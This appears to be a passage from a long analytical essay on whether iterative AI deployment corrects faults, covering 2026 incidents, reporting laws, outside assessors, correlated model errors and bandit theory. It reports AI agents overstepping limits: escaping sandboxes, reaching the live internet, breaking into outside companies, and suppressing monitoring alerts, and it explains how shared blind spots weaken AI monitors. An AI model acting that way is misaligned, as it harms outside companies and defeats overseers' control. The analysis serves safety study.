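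On 20 September another agent, still in training, got past its limits. It should have been able to search only a stored copy of the web, but when its search tool returned irrelevant results, it found a way to reach a public chatbot on the live internet. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

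OpenAI later said the stop lasted 11 days, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. The 11 days run from the incident to 1 October, when training resumed. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the first run, so most of its training may have stopped for slightly less time.

During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that OpenAI had not published enough to show how likely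 the model was to cause harm.

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company also barred internet access. ITHome describes a new "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In late October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

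### What a returning fault can show

One way to tell whether a developer has corrected a fault is to see whether it recurs. In July 2026, an agent working on a task went beyond the limits OpenAI had set and reached outside systems. A similar incident happened in September, about a month after OpenAI had announced stronger research environments and broader monitoring.

On the favourable reading, the loop worked because OpenAI noticed each failure, stopped valuable work and made changes before continuing. The second incident was also much less harmful, since it involved one agent querying a chatbot, whereas hundreds of agents had attacked a company in the first. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told the Science Media Centre that it was "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short.

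The unfavourable reading is that OpenAI fixed particular weaknesses in its environments, but the models remained willing to look for others. Barez also gave a reason for this reading when he warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared doesn't necessarily remove the underlying cause. OpenAI said that the training reward in the September run had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, but the penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent it.

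A single recurrence after a repair can be strong evidence against a nearly complete repair, but it is weak evidence against a partial one. Suppose that without any repair, agents would get past their limits twice a month on average, at random times. The chance of at least one such incident in a month is then 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. If the repair halves the rate, the chance is still 63%, so an incident does little to distinguish that repair from one that had no effect. If the repair prevents 95% of incidents, the chance falls to about 10%.

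The number of incidents also depends on the number of training runs, so a repair that makes each run four times safer leaves it unchanged if the developer carries out four times as many runs. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but nobody can tell whether OpenAI's agents were becoming safer without the number of runs and the dates and severity of the incidents. OpenAI could publish this information, and it would be better evidence than the pauses or the lawsuit.

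On the public evidence, OpenAI responded to both incidents, but its August repairs were incomplete. The October changes look more thorough. Barring live internet access during all frontier model training removes many possible routes at once, and using agents to attack the environments can expose openings that no incident has revealed. Neither change makes the models less likely to look for a way out. That tendency matters more in internal deployment, where, as ITHome notes, OpenAI's staff may give a model access to the wider internet, workplace messages and the company's code.

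### Failures in testing and training

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing a test, and the September agent was in training. One of the two models in the July test was already available to the public, but both failures happened in OpenAI's own work, not in customers' use. Releasing the models more gradually would therefore not have revealed the failures or contained the harm. Limiting a new model to a thousand customers doesn't protect a company that the model attacks during a test.

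Iterative deployment in the usual sense is therefore the wrong remedy for this kind of failure. OpenAI still learned by trial and error, but it ran the trials in its own laboratory, and an error harmed at least one outside company. Before developers run a capable model at all, they need some of the caution they associate with release.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also gives defenders less support than it may seem to. OpenAI found the failure in its own tests and kept the system from the public, which is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense. Earlier models' behavior may have shown OpenAI what to test for, which would be a benefit of iteration, but OpenAI did not need a public release to learn that this model was unready.

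### Why a developer may leave a known fault alone

A developer has a financial reason to repair a fault only if the repair costs it less than the fault does. Suppose a fault causes $100 million of harm a year, mostly to outsiders, and repairing it would delay a release and cost the developer $30 million. Society would gain $70 million in the first year from the repair. But if the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, through lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity, the repair would save it only $20 million that year. A developer that considered only its first-year finances would leave the fault alone, even if it understood the fault perfectly.

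Competition discourages companies from delaying releases to make repairs, since a delay also lets rivals move ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", as quoted in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that the industry had to slow down. He also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until 2027, citing safety concerns, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The postponement is evidence that OpenAI will give up something for safety, but the company made this decision and both of its pauses under intense public attention. WVIA also reports that independent researchers found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.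 A company's behaviour under public scrutiny may be a poor guide to how it handles faults that only its own staff know about.

The executives responsible for a company's revenue usually also decide how much of it to give up for safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, an internal group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can intervene.

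A developer can make a commitment in advance, but it can also change that commitment later. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for its models. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One serious argument for the change is that pausing could let careless rivals take the lead. Another is that an unconditional promise is worth little if everyone expects the company to abandon it under pressure.

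If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, at most one would have to pause at any time, because only one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners, none would have to pause, even if they all thought their safeguards inadequate. A conditional pledge like this can only work for the whole industry if something else makes the other developers stop too. Amodei's September essay proposes coordination among companies and governments for that purpose. The rule still allows voluntary pauses, such as Anthropic's halt to its cybersecurity evaluations in July.

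### Learning from rivals' experiments

Unlike an ordinary bandit learner, AI developers can learn from one another's choices as well as their own. This might speed up correction, but economists have found that learners in this situation are tempted to let others do the experimenting.

In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (2005), Keller, Rady and Cripps consider several players who each divide their time between a safe arm and a risky one. The safe arm yields a known amount, s, per unit of time. The risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. If it is good, it yields lump sums at random times with frequency λ, averaging a larger amount, g, per unit of time. If it is bad, it yields nothing. The players see each other's results, so they all become more pessimistic the longer they try the risky arm without success.

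A player on its own should give up once the probability that the risky arm is good falls to

p₁ = r·s / [r·g + λ(g − s)],

where r measures how strongly it prefers payoffs now to payoffs later. If N players want to maximise their combined payoff, they should continue until the probability falls to

p_N = r·s / [r·g + Nλ(g − s)].

The second threshold is lower because when one player succeeds, all N players learn to switch to the better arm. With s = 1, g = 2 and r = λ, a lone player gives up at 1/3, while a group of five should continue until 1/7.

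Players who care only about their own payoffs don't continue that far. Each would like the others to run the trials, since it sees the results either way. If they switch between trying and watching only a limited number of times, they stop at about 1/3, as each would alone. They can do better by taking turns very often, but they still learn more slowly than is best for the group.

In this theory players take too few risks, whereas critics complain that AI developers release risky systems too readily. The difference arises because the model leaves out two features of the AI industry that encourage risk-taking. First, developers compete for customers, so a developer that waits for a rival's results may lose its customers to that rival, while the model's players lose nothing by letting someone else go first. Second, part of the harm from a bad release falls on outsiders, while each player in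 the model bears all the losses from its own trials.

The theory fits research on safeguards much better. If a developer spends six months finding out whether a safer training method works, it alone bears the delay, while its rivals can use any published result at once. So labs that race may experiment too much with new capabilities and too little with ways to make them safe. More public releases would not correct that imbalance, but shared funding for safety research could, as could an agreement under which each lab tries a different safeguard and publishes the outcome.

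Keller, Rady and Cripps also assume that all results are public. Anthropic searched for its own break-ins after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the disclosure put no burden on Anthropic. If developers keep failures secret, each has to discover the same fault through its own accident. But disclosing a failure may hurt the developer. In his lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's published reports that some of its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects prosecutors to use its findings has a reason to publish less, or to search less hard for failures.

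### Reporting duties and lawsuits

Reporting laws reduce this problem by requiring every developer to disclose certain failures. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In the European Union, developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet both sets of duties.

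The Californian law covers only loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape oversight. An agent that breaks into a company without injuring anyone may fall outside these categories. OpenAI waited four weeks before disclosing the Medicare breach. If the law had covered that incident, its 15-day limit would have roughly halved the wait, but the report would have gone to an office in California, not to the Australian agency.

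Reporting a fault doesn't oblige anyone to fix it, though it makes inaction harder to defend. Courts can order changes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI answered that California was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has produced since July.

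The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 known incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than half of what OpenAI has been spending each day to search its records for similar incidents. A court might reach a far larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of customers misled. If it didn't, the penalties would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions, and the order to change its practices would matter much more.

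The suit also conflicts with OpenAI's general case for release. The company's leaders have argued that power over AI should be widely distributed, so that more of the world can help build systems to withstand and recover from AI's failures. They compared this to making cars safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). But traffic laws bind manufacturers and drivers whether they agree or not, and Bonta is in effect asking a court to bind OpenAI in the same way.

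### Outside assessors and Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" to Anthropic's systems. They would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman replied that evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that OpenAI would do the same. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that within a week, experts backed by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had set out conditions for such arrangements.

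Outsiders had worked with OpenAI before, under tight limits. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

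On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. The terms come from the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, and from the assessors' statements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Main limits |
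|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a second study still needs an agreed scope |
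| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Many safety researchers said that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors could not read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can freely interview only people OpenAI has approved. Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees tell outsiders about things the outsiders have overlooked. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen (NPR report carried by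 Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the Hugging Face investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two other safety researchers, so he has a grievance, but he also knows better than most people what outside investigators need. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, makes similar criticisms.

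The strongest evidence comes from Transluce, an assessor that chose to take part, which says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. On the plain meaning of Altman's words, the November arrangement doesn't fulfil his pledge. It could still be a step towards doing so, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting a different commitment, the White House accord. Six technology companies signed this voluntary agreement in September, and it includes independent assessment of their safety controls.

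The new terms are nevertheless better than June's. Transluce controls the text of its report, takes no payment from OpenAI, and will list which access it requested and which OpenAI refused. Apollo is also allowed to explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still withhold information, but readers will know that it did, which gives the company a reason to refuse less often.

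The most serious gap for correction, which Mowshowitz identifies, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. They may find new faults without learning whether it has fixed the old ones. An Illinois law comes closer to doing this. From January 2028, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Until then, much depends on OpenAI's board. Transluce will give its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, including any about models that only OpenAI's staff can use. The committee can press the company to act on them, but Transluce can't tell the public what it found in those internal models, so outsiders will have trouble judging whether the company fixed the problems.

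## Errors shared by many systems

AI developers train on much of the same public text with similar methods, sometimes build on the same base model, and may hire the same company to test the result. A mistake in any of these can turn up in many systems at once. This counts against the defenders' fourth premise, that failures come separately and people can therefore switch from a faulty system to others that still work.

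### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety can all lose their crop to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. A firm can use its own human evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that for some algorithms, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof requires that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the top candidate, either ranking's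 first choice is better on average than its second. It also requires that the firm choosing second does better if the firm choosing first used a less accurate ranking.

Suppose one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are worth nothing to either firm. Each firm's evaluator ranks the excellent candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. For the algorithm, the figures are 70%, 15% and 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever the algorithm ranks that person first or second, which is 85% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the firm that chooses first succeeds 60% of the time. When it fails, the other firm's independent ranking succeeds 70% of the time, so the total is

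60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

A firm that keeps its own evaluator while its rival uses the algorithm gets the excellent candidate 40.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% if it also uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, and lose the benefit of a second opinion. AI developers could lose the same benefit if they all adopted the best available safety method, because no other method would be in use to catch what it missed.

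The loss in this example is small, and it may often be small in practice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and found that firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection would, but they were accurate enough to make up for it.

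But averages can look acceptable even when some people are rejected everywhere. In another simulation, each of 20 firms ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of those left out may have been unsuitable, but most had no real second chance because the other firms' models tended to agree.

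### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Accurate models agree on most questions just by being right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

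Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Accurate models shared more mistakes even when different companies had made them. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

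Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure, which they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on 52% of the questions (0.7² + 0.3²/3). If they actually agree on 76%, their score is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. CAPA also accounts for how confident each model is in each answer.

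Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and an unusual architecture didn't seem to be enough to avoid it.

Both studies used multiple-choice tests, which are very different from an agent working for hours on someone's computer. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Good models may choose those answers, as good students do, without sharing a hidden flaw. Complete agreement on a wrong answer is also rare. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of those questions, and all but one model did on six more.

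Newer evidence suggests that models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The study covers one narrow subject, and the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but it would be hard to explain if the errors were independent.

### What ten similar systems are worth as evidence

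If systems make the same mistakes, each additional one tells us less. Suppose n systems have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be if they were independent. They are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent systems. With ten systems and a correlation of 0.6, this is 10/6.4, or about 1.6. Adding more hardly helps, since even a hundred such systems are worth less than 1.7.

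The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on the first leaderboard is a rate of agreement on wrong answers, not a correlation, so it can't be used as ρ. They measured a correlation in their résumé data, where human raters and 20 models judged how well applicants fitted jobs. A model's error was its difference from the human rating, and the errors of a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula, the 20 models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a mistake by the human rater counts as an error by every model, which raises the measured correlation.

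The formula assumes that every pair of systems is equally correlated and that we want to average their results. It also leaves out any constant bias that all the systems share, which averaging can't remove. It is still a useful warning for iterative deployment. If ten developers use the same training method and none reports a problem, that is much weaker evidence than ten independent successes. Developers can still learn from deployment in this case, but they need more systems, or more varied ones, to learn the same amount.

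### When the alternatives fail too

Correlated errors also make backups less useful. Suppose a system and its backup each fail 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both fail 0.01% of the time. Now suppose that 60% of the time a common cause makes them succeed or fail together, which gives a correlation of 0.6. Both then fail about 0.6% of the time, so the backup removes only about 40% of the risk instead of 99%. Adding eight more systems with the same common cause would barely reduce the risk further.

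The correlation between pairs of systems doesn't determine how often a whole group fails together, so the figure would be different if the systems' failures were related differently. Shared failures matter when people most need an alternative, and leaderboard scores provide little evidence about whether systems fail together at those times.

Taking a vote among several models has the same weakness. If 15 independent models were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 99.6% of the time. In the Colombian study, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. Part of the gap may come from giving weaker models an equal vote. But at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

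### Monitors with the same blind spots

Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, because people can't review everything a system does. If the monitoring model makes the same mistakes as the system it checks, the feedback developers get is wrong as well.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-form answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. This was partly because those models were more accurate, but the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger model from Meta 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Meta model 51%.

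Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as a mistake. A weaker monitor watching a stronger system may therefore raise many false alarms and still miss the errors it shares with that system.

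A monitor that shares the system's errors is worse for a developer than having less evidence. Suppose a system does something harmful in 1,000 of every million sessions, and the developer believes its monitor catches 90% of such cases. If the monitor actually shares the system's misjudgement in 600 of them and catches 90% of the other 400, it reports 360, and the developer estimates that about 400 sessions were harmful. The developer then repairs every fault it can see and the reports fall to zero, but at least 600 harmful sessions per million remain. A bandit learner with the same problem would keep receiving payoffs that were too high.

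Shared errors can also limit what one model learns from another. Goel and colleagues trained a stronger model on a weaker one's answers in 12 pairs of models. The stronger model improved more when the two had initially made different mistakes, but they caution that this correlation doesn't establish a cause.

The small effect of sharing a company in the leaderboard data suggests that using a monitor from another company won't help much. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as a record of network traffic or careful human review of a random sample of sessions, are likely to be more independent. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each judge on each model against answers known to be correct, which would at least show how much to trust its scores. OpenAI's auditing agents and the AI agents that helped outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack need this kind of check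 too.

### Four developers and one tester

Developers can also share errors because they use the same supplier. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all entered real organisations' systems during tests involving the same contractor, Irregular. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's Muse Spark models exploited a vulnerability at another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini broke into the three companies in May, cracking a password at one and using login details from public repositories to enter the other two. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* explains that OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

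Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to one test, in which a model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's database. Irregular had invented the company's name without realising that it matched a real web domain, and the test machines could reach the internet. A few models attacked the real site, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which helps explain why nobody noticed.

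Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents are therefore about managing a supplier, whereas four independent losses of control would be about what models can do. That is largely right, and it is overcounting to treat the incidents as four separate warnings about AI models. But Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's claim that the incidents were not materially separate. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Anthropic's account supports him. Its three incidents all involved the unintended internet access, but they came from three different test scenarios, and only one involved the matching name.

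The models reached real companies because the tests accidentally gave them internet access, but they differed in what they did once they had reason to think the companies were real. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 continued, while a newer research model stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. If these accounts are accurate, the willingness to continue was a fault of particular models rather than of the tests.

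One way to distinguish a testing fault from a model fault is to ask whether correcting the test would have prevented the harm. With Irregular, closing the internet connection would probably have been enough, but it would not have been in the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* also points out this difference.

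### One discovery can protect everyone

Defenders reasonably reply that a shared error needs to be discovered only once. The Irregular case is their best example. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins within days of finding them, and Irregular corrected the fault before Anthropic's public announcement. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* reports that Irregular also notified all the affected developers in late July. Google and Meta learned of a problem in their own tests because a competitor had searched its records. If each had used a different tester with a different fault, they would have learned much less from Anthropic's search.

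Bandit theory supports this reply. When one arm's payoff gives information about other arms' payoffs, as in the problems Slivkins, Xu and Zuo studied, a learner can rule out many bad arms after trying only a few.

Repairing every system that shares a fault after the first incident can prevent many others. Suppose ten systems share a fault that makes each of them cause a serious incident once a year on average, at random times. If each developer discovers the fault only through its own incident and then takes two weeks to repair it, there will be about 10.4 incidents in total. If the developers repair all ten systems within two weeks of the first incident, there will be about 1.4. If they take twelve weeks, there will be about 3.3.

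This benefit depends on the failure appearing in one system before the others. A software update that goes to every system on the same day, or an attack that works against all of them, may leave no time to learn from the first failure. Developers can sometimes create that time by adding a shared component to one system and waiting before they add it to the rest. With Irregular, all four developers' models had already broken into real systems by the time of the discovery, so it could only prevent further incidents.

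Others also have to hear about the failure. Google told the affected companies but thought its incidents didn't warrant public disclosure, since they had caused no harm. A private warning from Irregular could reach its customers, but other testing companies might have been making the same mistake. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends sharing information publicly as well as telling the government and those affected.

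Finally, someone has to be able to fix the fault everywhere before it does more damage. Irregular could do this by disabling one test. A false belief that many models learned from the same training data is much harder to remove, because each developer has to find it in its own model and then retrain or add a safeguard. The developer that discovers it may not know whom to warn, since models with no known connection, like Google's and Writer's, can make nearly identical mistakes.

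## Jumps in capability between releases

Repairing a fault in one system makes the next system safer only if the repair still works there. The defenders' fifth premise is that it usually will, because each system resembles the one before. A capability jump is a gain so large that nobody can predict the later system's failures from the earlier one's. After such a jump, the developer could no longer rely on lessons from the earlier system's use to make the later one safer.

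### Bandits whose payoffs change

UCB1 learns well because each arm's average payoff stays the same. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) studied bandits whose average payoffs hold steady for a while and then change abruptly, without warning. They also measured regret more strictly, by comparing the learner with someone who always plays the arm that is best at the time.

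One of their simulations has three arms and 10,000 rounds. The first arm gives an average reward of 0.5 and the second 0.3. The third averages 0.4, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it averages 0.9. UCB1 detects the improvement quickly because it has played the third arm too rarely for its estimate to be reliable. When that arm drops back to 0.4, UCB1 takes a very long time to return to the first one. By then its record of the third arm includes roughly 2,000 rewards averaging 0.9. If every new reward is 0.4, the average needs another 8,000 plays to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remain. The uncertainty bonus shortens the delay only a little, since UCB1 has played both arms often.

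A long record of good results makes a bandit learner slow to detect a change for the worse. A developer runs the same risk if it treats a safeguard's success on five models in a row as strong evidence that the safeguard will work on the sixth.

The remedy is to rely less on old payoffs. Sliding-window UCB calculates its scores from only the most recent rounds. Discounted UCB keeps every payoff but gives it less weight with each round that passes. If the weight shrinks by 1% a round, a payoff from 100 rounds ago counts 37% as much as a new one, and a payoff from 500 rounds ago counts less than 1% as much.

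If the payoffs change Υ times in T rounds, sliding-window UCB chooses a bad arm at most about √(Υ T ln T) times, ignoring constant factors. Garivier and Moulines proved that when payoffs can change, no method can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. UCB1's regret can grow much faster, at a rate of T / ln T. Between 10,000 rounds and a million, √T grows tenfold and T / ln T grows about 67-fold.

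To choose the best window, the learner has to know roughly how often the payoffs will change. Over 10,000 rounds, the formula gives a window of about 430 rounds if the payoffs change twice and 136 if they change twenty times. If changes continue at a constant rate, the upper bound on regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it no longer guarantees that the learner improves over time.

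### A limit on the total amount of change

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the averages drift as well as jump. They take the largest change in any arm's average from each round to the next and add these changes up over the whole run. The total must stay within a "variation budget", V. With K arms, no learner can then guarantee regret below the order of

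(KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

and they give a method that comes close to it.

The rate comes from a worst case in which the run is divided into batches. At the start of each batch, one arm is chosen at random to pay slightly more than the others, by ε. A learner needs about 1/ε² rounds to find that arm. If each batch lasts about that long, the learner loses around ε per round, and what it learned is useless in the next batch. There are about ε²T batches and each changes the payoffs by ε, so the total change is ε³T. Setting this equal to V gives ε = (V/T)^(1/3), and losing ε in each of T rounds gives a total loss of V^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

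With two arms and a budget of 1, again ignoring constant factors, the expression comes to about 585 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.058 per round. Over a million rounds with the same budget, it is about 12,600, or 0.013 per round, so the learner has improved. But if the budget also grows a hundredfold, the loss is about 58,500, or 0.058 per round again. The average loss shrinks only if the total change grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

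The budget is the same whether the change happens all at once or gradually, so smooth change does not guarantee successful learning. If gradual change never slows down, a learner can fail as badly as it would with sudden jumps.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) shows that using only a recent window of data, discounting older data, and restarting periodically all achieve the best possible order of regret. Developers have an advantage because they know when they release a new model and can repeat their tests then, but they have very few releases to learn from. If each release counts half as much as the one after it, a developer's whole history is worth less than two new releases (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A website with millions of visitors would still have enough data after such discounting, but a developer needs some reason to believe that its old evidence still applies. Defenders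 of gradual release usually argue that it does because AI progress is continuous.

### Three meanings of continuous progress

OpenAI's 2025 case for learning from current systems relied on that claim, which can mean at least three things:

- **Smooth scores.** Results on broad tests rise steadily.
- **Smooth behaviour.** A slightly more capable system behaves only slightly differently.
- **Smooth safeguards.** Protections weaken gradually, so developers get a warning before they fail.

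Iterative deployment depends on behaviour and safeguards changing smoothly between releases. Most of the published evidence is about scores, which can change smoothly even if behaviour or safeguards do not.

Suppose escaping from a sandbox takes 100 steps in a row without a mistake, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of escaping |
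|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |

The improvement per step is perfectly regular, yet within four releases escape goes from practically impossible to more likely than not. The second model's escapes, about one in 60 attempts, are some warning, but a developer would have to run many attempts before the next release to see one.

A new model can also show a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, kept trying where earlier models had given up. A developer who knew exactly how often the earlier models broke rules would still have known little about what a model would do after spending an hour looking for a way around a rule.

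Whether a safeguard weakens gradually depends on how it works. A monitor that reads a model's sessions may get slightly worse with each release, and the developer can track the decline, although a drop in its catch rate from 99% to 98% doubles the number of missed cases. A sandbox with a single hidden flaw holds completely until a model can find the flaw, and then it may not hold at all. The developer would have had no warning from the sandbox's perfect record.

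### The pace of progress in 2026

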